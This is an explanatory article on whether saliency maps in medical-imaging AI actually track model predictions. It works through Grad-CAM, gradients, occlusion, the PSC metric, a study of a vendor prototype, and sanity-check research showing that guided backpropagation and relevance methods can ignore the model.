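# When a vendor's saliency map does not track the model's prediction

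## What does it mean for a saliency map to track a prediction?

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that rates how important each part of an image is to a machine-learning model's output. Warm colours usually mark the most important parts. Radiologists see these maps more often than any other kind of explanation for such models. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for physicians, gives the example of a chest CT with a warm patch over the spot where the software detected a nodule.

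Some companies deliver an image model with its own explanation function, called a vendor tool. The customer receives a number, such as the probability of a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and a map presented as its explanation. The map is usually a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure computes it for a finished model. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the map and the number change together. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, lowered the accuracy of a commercial prototype without changing its maps.

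### From image to score

A computer stores a greyscale X-ray as a grid of brightness values. An image classifier is a function that turns this grid into one number per category. The documentation of xaitk-saliency, a toolkit for making saliency maps, describes a network that covers 1,000 kinds of object and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each. A chest X-ray model outputs fewer numbers, one for each finding, and that number is the finding's score.

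Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output to produce feature maps, which are grids with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs. The final layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the results. This sum, called the logit, can be any number. For a finding that is either present or absent, the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit $z$ into a score between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 giving a score of 0.5.

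The network processes all the pixels together and outputs only the scores. As the toolkit's documentation points out, the network has no mechanism for tracing part of the output back to part of the input. Somebody has to add one, and there are several ways to do it.

### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map shows, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the partial derivative of the output with respect to the pixel, and these derivatives together form the input gradient. *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours* describes how Wang computed the derivative of a model's bone-age estimate with respect to each pixel of a hand X-ray to find the areas that influenced the estimate. An input gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes in the image, not how much each pixel contributed to the score.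 For example, when a score is very close to 1, its gradient can be almost zero everywhere, even at the pixels that made the score high.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, write it in two steps. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map, with $N$ cells in all, let $A^k_i$ be the value in cell $i$, and let $z$ be the logit for the finding in question. The first step gives every feature map a weight $w_k$, which is the average gradient of the logit over all the cells of that map:

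$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_i}$$

The second step adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, which is the job of the function ReLU. What remains is the map $M$:

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The class maps in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) are coarse grids of only 7 by 7 cells, and software has to stretch a grid like that over the whole radiograph. The smooth blobs of colour in medical papers get much of their shape from this stretching.

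Occlusion measures how far the classifier's score falls when part of the image is covered, so it needs no gradients or feature maps. The tester covers one patch at a time, reruns the classifier and colours each patch by the size of the fall. A variant called RISE covers random areas instead, and its developers ran the model on up to 8,000 masked copies of a single image. The weakness of occlusion is that the cover itself may lower the score, regardless of what it hides, because something like a black square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data.

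Researchers use the same idea to grade maps from other methods. In a deletion test, they erase the image bit by bit, starting with the part ranked highest on the map, and plot the score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve.

### Tracking, worked through on four patches

A map tracks a score if it changes when the score changes and stays the same when the score does. Decoupling is a failure of either condition. Both conditions matter because a map that never changes trivially satisfies the second.

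Suppose an image has four patches with brightness values (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The model takes their weighted sum with weights (4, 0, 0, 0), adds a bias of −2 and applies the logistic function, so only patch 1 affects the score. The logit is 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6 and the score is about 0.83. Lowering patch 1 to 0.1 reduces the logit to −1.6 and the score to about 0.17, while lowering patch 2 instead leaves the score unchanged.

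We now attach four maps to this model. The first is a fixed template that always marks patch 1. The second shows the brightness of each patch. The third is the input gradient of the score, and the fourth comes from occlusion, with covered patches set to 0.

| Image | Score | Fixed template | Brightness map | Input gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.56, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0) |
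| Patch 1 lowered | 0.17 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.56, 0, 0, 0) | (0.05, 0, 0, 0) |
| Patch 2 lowered | 0.83 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.56, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0) |

The template marks exactly the right patch, but it fails when patch 1 goes dark because the map stays the same while the score falls from 0.83 to 0.17. The brightness map fails when patch 2 goes dark because it changes while the score does not. Occlusion passes both tests, at least before any rescaling for display.

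The input gradient comes straight from the model and correctly measures its sensitivity, yet it is 0.56 for patch 1 both before and after the score falls from 0.83 to 0.17, because the logistic curve is equally steep at those two scores. Halfway down, at a patch value of 0.5, the gradient is 1.0, so a tester who also tried that value would see the map change. One altered image is therefore weak evidence of decoupling, and decoupling alone does not prove that a map ignores the model. Still, a customer cannot learn from two identical maps why one image scored 0.83 and the other 0.17.

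Grad-CAM can produce the brightness map. If the four patches are treated as a single feature map, the average gradient of the logit is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies every patch by 1 and returns the brightness values unchanged. The averaging loses the information that only patch 1 affects the logit. Many common architectures avoid this loss because they average each final feature map over all positions before weighting it, which makes the gradient the same at every position. The loss can occur in others. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, which gives (3.6, 0, 0, 0) on the toy model. This map singles out patch 1, but HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in the deletion tests that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) ran on a breast MRI model, with an area under the curve of 0.417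 against 0.336, where smaller is better.

Tracking also differs from faithfulness, which *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's actual decision-making. A map that coloured patch 4 with an intensity equal to the score would track the prediction perfectly but be wrong about everything else. Tracking is useful because anyone with a set of altered images and their scores and maps can check it.

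### Plausibility and localisation

People usually judge a saliency map by looking at it rather than by altering the image. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person, regardless of what the model used to make its prediction. Localisation is a related but more rigorous measure of how well the map overlaps the area where an expert marks the finding.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, on ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set that served as the human benchmark. The researchers applied a threshold to each map to get an outline, then measured its overlap with the reference by dividing the shared area by the combined area. They also counted a hit when the map's hottest point lay inside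 the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best, but the paper's preprint reports that its overlap was on average 26.6% below that of the human benchmark. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the preprint reports excellent classification, with an AUC of 0.969 (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one), but a hit rate of only 35.7%.

These results cannot settle whether the maps explain the model. Neither overlap nor hit rate is calculated from the model's score, and according to the preprint, poor localisation could be due to the model or the saliency method. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM did localise better where the model was more confident, but that pattern comes from comparing different patients, whereas tracking concerns what happens to the map when the score for an image changes.

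Good localisation is not a reliable sign that a map tracks the prediction, either. Qiu built a map that does not involve the classifier. It marks the patches of an X-ray that look unusual next to the same patches in 1,000 other radiographs, as measured by a second network that never received disease labels. Qiu then drew a box around the strongest area and counted it as correct if its overlap with a radiologist's box reached 10%. Averaged over eight findings, this map succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 48.4% for its forerunner, class activation mapping. Qiu does not claim that the methods are equivalent, and Grad-CAM was significantly better in two of three training runs. But a map with no access to the classifier found the disease about as often as maps computed from it. Because the heart is always in roughly the same place, even a box in a fixed position could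 pass a similarly loose test for an enlarged heart every time, like the fixed template in the toy example.

Akter and colleagues found another kind of mismatch between the two properties. They trained a brain tumour classifier with an extra objective that encourages Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose hottest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. Of three tests of whether the marked areas influenced the output, one improved, the deletion test got slightly worse (0.36 to 0.41) and the third stayed at 0.57. The study shows that better localisation need not bring a stronger link to the output, but it covers only one dataset and one architecture, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

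A saliency map can also look wrong to a radiologist and still track the model's prediction. Durak and colleagues mention pneumothorax models that rely on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. An accurate map of such a model would highlight the drain. That map would be very useful, because it would show that the model recognises treatment instead of disease.

All of these localisation figures come from research models whose internals the investigators could inspect. A hospital can rarely do this with a product it buys.

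### What an outsider can get at

The developer of a model, or anyone with an open copy of it, can access its weights, gradients and intermediate activations. Input gradients and Grad-CAM require this access. Anyone who has it can also run a randomisation test, which replaces the learned weights with random ones and checks whether the saliency map changes.

Query access is narrower: the tester can submit images and receive outputs but cannot see the model's internals. This is enough to run occlusion and RISE, and the xaitk-saliency documentation recommends methods of this type when security or a contract prevents access to the internals. If the system returns the vendor's map with each score, the tester can also repeat the four-patch experiment on real images by altering one region at a time and comparing the resulting scores and maps.

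A finished product may offer less than that. It shows a score and a map for the current patient, and the user may have no way to submit an altered image and no information about how the software made the map. Comparing different patients' images is a poor substitute, because they differ in far more than one patch. Near-identical maps for a very high and a very low score would justify suspicion, but little more. In the table above, the fixed template and the input gradient both mark only patch 1 in every row. A tester with query access could set patch 1 to 0.5 and see the gradient rise to 1.0 while the template stayed the same, provided the product did not rescale its colours for each image. Someone with only the three finished maps could not tell which of the two came from the model.

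## What was found when a commercial vendor's prototype was tested?

Zhang and colleagues, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Massachusetts General Hospital, tested the vendor's prototype by making very small changes to the pixel values of chest radiographs and comparing its output before and after. Its AUC fell by an average of 8.6% across four findings, while its saliency maps stayed almost the same. The team could not see the prototype's architecture or weights, so they worked out the changes using models they had trained themselves. Most of the study's numbers also come from those models, and the prototype result is hard to judge without them.

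The team had started with the opposite failure. In a December 2021 preprint, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered radiographs so that the map moved towards a pattern they chose while the model kept its original prediction. They followed it with a conference paper, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2022). In the finished study, Zhang and colleagues cover both failures and add the commercial prototype and a test with human readers. Yanagawa and Sato wrote a commentary on the study for the same issue of the journal.

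### The team's own models

Zhang and colleagues used 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. They used 191,027 to train and validate their own classifiers and kept the other 202 for the tests. The classifiers were two common convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, trained to recognise five findings: atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Both networks had an average AUC of 0.88 on unaltered images. The team repeated the experiments with a third network on 7,022 brain MR images and report similar conclusions.

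The test covered seven ways of making a saliency map. Three were the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, and Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a filtered gradient to show finer detail. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and XRAI pools the importance of single pixels into regions.

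Zhang and colleagues test two parts of tracking separately: sensitivity (the map changes when the prediction changes) and robustness (the map stays the same when the prediction stays the same).

To test sensitivity, the team used an optimisation procedure to search for a tiny change to each radiograph that would flip the prediction for a given finding without changing the map. In one example, the DenseNet's probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1% to 2%, yet the maps still highlighted much the same regions. Their structural similarity index (SSIM) was above 0.76. SSIM compares two pictures by local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if they are identical.

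To test robustness, the team reversed the search, looking for an altered image that kept its score while the map moved towards a square in the top right corner. This search also succeeded. In the example they show, the highlighted area shifted towards the corner under all seven methods, and the probability of atelectasis stayed close to its original 58.1%.

### How PSC works

Prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) puts a number on tracking. A tester alters each image in a set and records how far the score moved and how far the map moved. PSC is the Pearson correlation between these two lists of changes:

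$$\mathrm{PSC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the change in the score for image $i$, $c_i$ is the change in its map, and the bars mark averages. PSC runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the map's changes rise in exact proportion to the score's, and 0 means no linear relation between them. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as a high correlation.

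They measure both kinds of change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\Big(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Big) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they do not overlap. A score of 0.9 for a finding gives the distribution (0.9, 0.1) over "present" and "absent". If the score falls to 0.1, the new distribution is (0.1, 0.9). The average of the two is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy $H$ of 1, while each original distribution has an entropy of 0.469. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. We turn a map into a distribution by dividing its values by their sum.

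Two hypothetical tools explain the same model, and each tool's map only divides its colour between the left and right halves of the image. The table shows the share of colour on the left before and after five images are altered.

| Pair | Score | Score change | Tool A, left half | Map change | Tool B, left half | Map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.119 |
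| 2 | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.029 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.029 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.029 |
| **PSC** | | | | **0.96** | | **0.27** |

Tool A's map changes most when the score does. Tool B's map changes as much for pair 4, where the score hardly moved, as for pair 1, where the score fell sharply. It even changes for pair 5, where the score stayed at 0.90. This gives Tool B a PSC of 0.27, slightly above the best values that Zhang and colleagues measured.

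PSC does not depend on the absolute size of the changes, so if all of tool A's map changes were a hundred times smaller, its PSC would still be 0.96, although nobody could see the map change. A map that never changes has no PSC, because the formula divides by zero. Scaling the maps to a sum of 1 also removes any change in overall intensity. In the four-patch example, darkening patch 1 took the occlusion map from (0.71, 0, 0, 0) to (0.05, 0, 0, 0). Both become (1, 0, 0, 0) after scaling, so the divergence would be 0 even though the map clearly followed the score. It therefore makes sense to read PSC together with a second measure of how much the maps changed, as the team do with SSIM.

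### Low correlations on open models

Each cell in the next table gives the value for ResNet-152 first and DenseNet-121 second, averaged over the five findings.

| Method | Sensitivity: SSIM with original map | Sensitivity: PSC | Robustness: SSIM with original map | Robustness: PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Gradient × image | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
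| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.04 / 0.09 |

In the sensitivity test, the networks' AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so almost every patient with the finding scored below almost every patient without it. The maps nevertheless kept an average similarity of at least 0.76. In the robustness test, the AUC stayed at 0.88 but the maps shifted substantially. Their similarity to the square in the corner reached 0.65 for Grad-CAM and between 0.74 and 0.94 for the other methods.

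In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues give the highest PSC as 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). The highest values in their tables are 0.26 and 0.13, a discrepancy too small to matter. The intervals are wide, probably because the test set has only 202 images. The textbook formula for a correlation of 0.25 with that sample size gives the same interval. The ranking of the methods also differs between the two networks. Integrated gradients has a PSC of 0.04 on one and 0.25 on the other, so these results are a poor basis for choosing a method.

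Using several methods at once wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that even if different methods give consistent maps, they may all be unfaithful to the prediction.

The team searched for images on which the map does not track the score, so the low correlations are close to a worst case. The PSC could be much higher on ordinary radiographs of ordinary patients. The team defined robustness in terms of random transformations of an image, but tested deliberately chosen ones. The experiments do establish that none of the seven methods guarantees that the map tracks the score, because the search would have failed on any method that did.

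The PSC values are less informative for robustness than for sensitivity. The search kept the scores almost constant, so if PSC is calculated over those image pairs alone, it correlates changes in the map with score changes close to zero. PSC could then easily be near zero even for a stable map. The drop in SSIM to between 0.32 and 0.54 is better evidence that the maps changed.

Another, more basic objection to the sensitivity test is that a map of the areas a model relies on might be right to stay the same when the score flips. Pleural effusion usually collects at the base of the lung, so a model may rely on that area both when it outputs 90% and when it outputs 5%. This is a fair defence if the map is only meant to show location. But a radiologist who sees a warm-coloured patch next to "atelectasis 67.1%" will probably take it as a reason for the high score, and nearly the same patch appeared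 next to a score of 2%.

Other researchers have used different tests and also reached negative conclusions. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used two large public radiology datasets to test how well maps localised abnormalities, how randomising the network affected them, and how closely maps from separately trained models agreed. Zhang and colleagues object that these tests reveal general properties of a method but cannot measure whether a particular model's maps follow its predictions. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, tested methods on musculoskeletal X-rays and found none that met all four of their criteria.

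Venkatesh and colleagues also report that five methods, including Grad-CAM and the input gradient, passed a sensitivity test. In this line of research, "sensitivity" usually refers to how the map responds to changes in the model's weights. A map can pass such a test and still not respond when a small change to the image moves the score, so the result may not contradict the other findings. Both studies add to the doubts about common saliency methods, but neither replicates the prototype result, because they examined research models rather than a vendor's tool.

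### The vendor's prototype

Zhang and colleagues had only query access to the prototype, so they made the altered images with three of their own models. They relied on the alterations to fool the prototype too, since those that fool one network often fool another. The comparison covered the four findings that the prototype shared with their models: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation and pleural effusion. The prototype produced its own saliency maps, which the team displayed in a different colour scheme to avoid what they called a conflict of interest.

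The average AUC drop of 8.6% on these findings was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The saliency maps also changed, but their similarity to the original maps stayed above 0.88 for each of the four findings. In the abstract, the team write that the drop occurred "without affecting the saliency map".

Whether 0.88 is high depends on what the maps look like. The experiments on open models give a rough comparison: SSIM fell to between 0.32 and 0.54 when the team shifted the maps towards the corner. But two maps with large blank areas can have a fairly high SSIM even if their coloured spots differ. Zhang and colleagues don't report the SSIM between the prototype's maps for two unrelated patients, which would show whether 0.88 is high.

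They also do not state the prototype's starting AUC, or whether the 8.6% drop is relative or in percentage points. The two readings can give similar results. If the AUC had started at 0.85 (an invented figure), it would have ended at about 0.78 after a relative drop and 0.76 after a drop in percentage points.

The modest size of the drop is a bigger problem for the interpretation. The team's own networks went from good accuracy to almost complete reversal, whereas the prototype kept most of its accuracy. Its scores may have changed only a little on most images. If so, a map that tracked them perfectly would also have changed only a little, and an SSIM above 0.88 would be unsurprising. The drop in AUC doesn't rule this out, because AUC depends only on how the patients' scores are ordered, and a small change can lower it by putting a healthy patient just above a sick one. A PSC for the prototype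 would have helped because it compares score and map image by image, but the team did not report one.

The paper shows one example for each of the four findings. In each example, the predicted probability changed a lot and the map changed very little, which is clearly decoupling. The examples prove that decoupling can happen in the vendor's system. We can't infer from them how often it happened in the test, especially since researchers naturally choose clear examples for a figure.

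In one respect, the prototype result is more telling than the results on open models. With the open models, the search had direct access to the saliency maps and could hold them in place. The team could not do this with the vendor's map, yet that map hardly changed. However, the team built the altered images to preserve the maps of their own models, and that effect may have transferred to the prototype along with the effect on the score.

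Zhang and colleagues do not name the vendor or the product, or say how the prototype computes its maps. They call it a research prototype in the text but "commercially available" in a figure caption, so it is unclear whether a hospital could have bought it. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue entry from the Radiological Society of North America, dates the study's online publication to 8 November 2023, so the prototype is at least that old. The entry also lists as a limitation that nobody has established whether the findings generalise to other models and datasets.

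We can't say why the maps stayed so similar without knowing the method used to make them. A genuine Grad-CAM map could behave this way, as the tests on open models show, and so could a map that does not depend on the score at all. The study contains no evidence that the vendor fabricated anything, and in the published abstract the team concludes only that the maps "could be irrelevant to the model output". In the discussion they also suggest that the maps may not be robust, but they report no robustness test of the prototype to support this.

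We also don't know how the prototype behaves on ordinary images. These vary because patients breathe in more or less deeply, lie down or stand up, and are imaged on different machines at different radiation doses. Such differences are much larger than the team's alterations, but no one has chosen them to make the map and the score diverge. Zhang and colleagues say they want to simulate variation in patients, diseases and imaging parameters in future work. Until someone does this with a vendor's system, the prototype result is best read as a demonstration that a commercial map can stay nearly the same while the score becomes wrong.

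### Could radiologists see the alterations?

Decoupling would be less worrying if a radiologist could tell that an image had been altered. To check this, the team asked two radiologists, both co-authors, to pick the altered image from each of 270 pairs of radiographs, which showed an original and its altered version in random order. The radiologists first practised on 150 other pairs with the answers given. All 270 test pairs came from the experiments on the team's own models, 120 from the sensitivity test and 150 from the robustness test.

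The radiologist with 15 years of experience in thoracic imaging picked the right image 121 times (44.8%). The other, with two years of postdoctoral experience, was right 63 times (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that even experts have difficulty spotting the alterations, but suggest that experience may help because the senior reader did much better.

Guessing on every pair would give about 135 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 8. The senior reader's 121 is compatible with guessing, which fits the claim that the alterations were invisible to that reader. But 63 is almost nine standard deviations below the average for guessing. A reader who is wrong three times out of four must be reacting to a real difference between the images and choosing the wrong one, unless readers could decline to answer and the team counted that as an error. The description of the task mentions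 no such option.

So the junior reader's result is weak support for the claim that the alterations cannot be seen. Comparing the two readers also provides little evidence about the effect of experience, because neither did better than chance. But the test made detection easier than it would be in a hospital. The readers knew that one image in each pair had been changed and saw the two side by side, while a radiologist at work sees one image and has no particular reason to suspect it.

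## Can an explanation method ignore the model it is meant to explain?

Zhang and colleagues deliberately altered images so that the saliency maps no longer tracked the model's scores. Some saliency methods, even when applied correctly to unaltered images, can produce nearly the same map whatever the model has learned. The best-documented example is guided backpropagation, the filtered gradient used in guided Grad-CAM. By 2016, researchers had noticed that its maps hardly change when the answer they are meant to explain changes.

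### Testing a map on a model that knows nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that each compare the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network that has learned nothing useful.

The first is the randomisation test. The team took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output towards the image and drawing new maps as they went. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and repeated the test on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing.

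In the second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these false labels right. The network could only do this by memorising the training set, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency map looks the same as one from a network trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing what connects the images to those labels.

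The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, and the team counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same in the first test however many layers the team randomised. In the second test, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image gave mixed results. Both methods give each pixel a sign that shows whether it raises or lowers the score. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible for several more steps of randomisation. If a display shows only the strength of each pixel and not its sign, a viewer could easily mistake a randomised network's map for a real explanation.

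The outline survives because these methods multiply by the image itself. Take the four-patch image from the toy example, with brightness values (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and multiply it by two gradients made of arbitrary numbers:

| | Gradient | Gradient × image |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (0.5, −0.8, 0.7, −0.4) | (0.45, −0.72, 0.07, −0.04) |
| Network 2 | (0.6, 0.7, −0.5, −0.9) | (0.54, 0.63, −0.05, −0.09) |

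The gradients have little in common, but both products are large for the two bright patches and small for the two dark ones. The rank correlation between the two maps, which compares only the order of their values, is 0.8 if we drop the signs and −0.2 if we keep them.

### Maps that resemble an edge detector

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes abruptly, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with various saliency maps and found a striking resemblance. The methods whose maps most resembled that output, guided backpropagation and its variants, were also the ones that hardly responded to randomisation.

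The team traced part of this resemblance to convolution, using a network with a single filter. The network slides the filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. For example, a row of six pixels might have brightness (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). At each pixel, a filter with arbitrary weights multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 0.5, then adds the products. The filter's output is positive only at the third and fourth pixels, where it is 0.25 and 0.95, and ReLU sets it to zero elsewhere. The gradient of the total with respect to the six pixels is (0, −2, −1, 1.5, 0.5, 0).

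The saliency map is coloured only around the jump in brightness. In a uniform area, ReLU lets through either every filter response or none, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. The pattern of responses that get through changes only at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. In a deep random network, the input gradient eventually turns into noise, so it passes the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation behaves differently.

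### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

To compute a gradient, software starts at the logit and works back through the network layer by layer. Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU unit on the way up and $R$ the gradient that reaches the same unit on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires $R$ to be positive:

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0], \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

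Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The extra condition removes everything that counts against the class and makes the pictures much cleaner. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed its drawback in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

The analysis begins with a small network that has one layer of random filters, followed by ReLU and a layer of random weights leading to the logits. If one patch of the image is written as a vector $p$, a filter $w$ responds to it only if $w\cdot p$ is positive, meaning that the filter points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. The map at this patch is the sum of the filters that responded, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the logit.

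In guided backpropagation, these multipliers can't be negative. The sum is therefore a weighted average of random filters that all lean towards the patch. Whatever they contain in other directions cancels out, and what they share remains. If the filter weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot p>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

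which points exactly in the direction of the patch. The same thing happens at every patch, so with enough filters the map approximates the input image, whichever logit the user asks about. In the ordinary gradient, the multipliers are positive as often as negative, so the shared part cancels out too and only noise is left.

Small filters make this easier. Nie and colleagues calculate that keeping the error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels. They extend the argument to deep random networks, where the behaviour barely changes.

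The proof does not apply directly to a trained network, because its filters are not random, so the evidence there comes mainly from experiments. Nie and colleagues gave a trained network, VGG-16, a photograph of a tabby cat and drew maps for its top answer and for several randomly chosen ones. The input gradient maps changed greatly from one answer to another, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They conclude that guided backpropagation partially recovers the image and is in principle unrelated to the network's decision.

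### How other methods lose the class

Guided backpropagation is one of the modified backpropagation methods, which send something other than the true gradient back through the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight of these methods in *When Explanations Lie*. For seven of them, the map was largely independent of the later layers, which turn general image features into a particular answer.

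Several of these methods distribute "relevance". The chosen class starts with relevance equal to its logit, and each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it. Under the common $z^+$ rule, a unit divides its relevance in proportion to the positive contributions it received and ignores the negative ones. We can write each layer's division as a matrix with no negative entries, and multiplying these matrices together gives the complete map.

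Suppose a network has two units per layer and every layer uses the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column gives the share of upper unit 1's relevance that goes to each of the two lower units, and the second column does the same for upper unit 2. The table shows the result if all the relevance starts at one class or the other.

| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
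|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After one layer the two maps disagree about which unit matters more, but after four they are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$. Any starting vector $v$ then gives $Cv = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c$. The class and the last layers affect only the number in brackets, which scales the whole map, and normalising the map for display removes that difference in scale.

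Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For instance, a matrix that rotates vectors keeps two perpendicular vectors perpendicular through any number of layers. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative weights and does not converge this way. DeepLIFT, the only one of the eight methods that did not converge, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues switched off this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others.

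On VGG-16, a $z^+$ method produced almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a picture containing a cat and a dog. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. Not every version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the problem. The version that uses the $z^+$ rule converges, but another version, which in many networks is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the image, does not.

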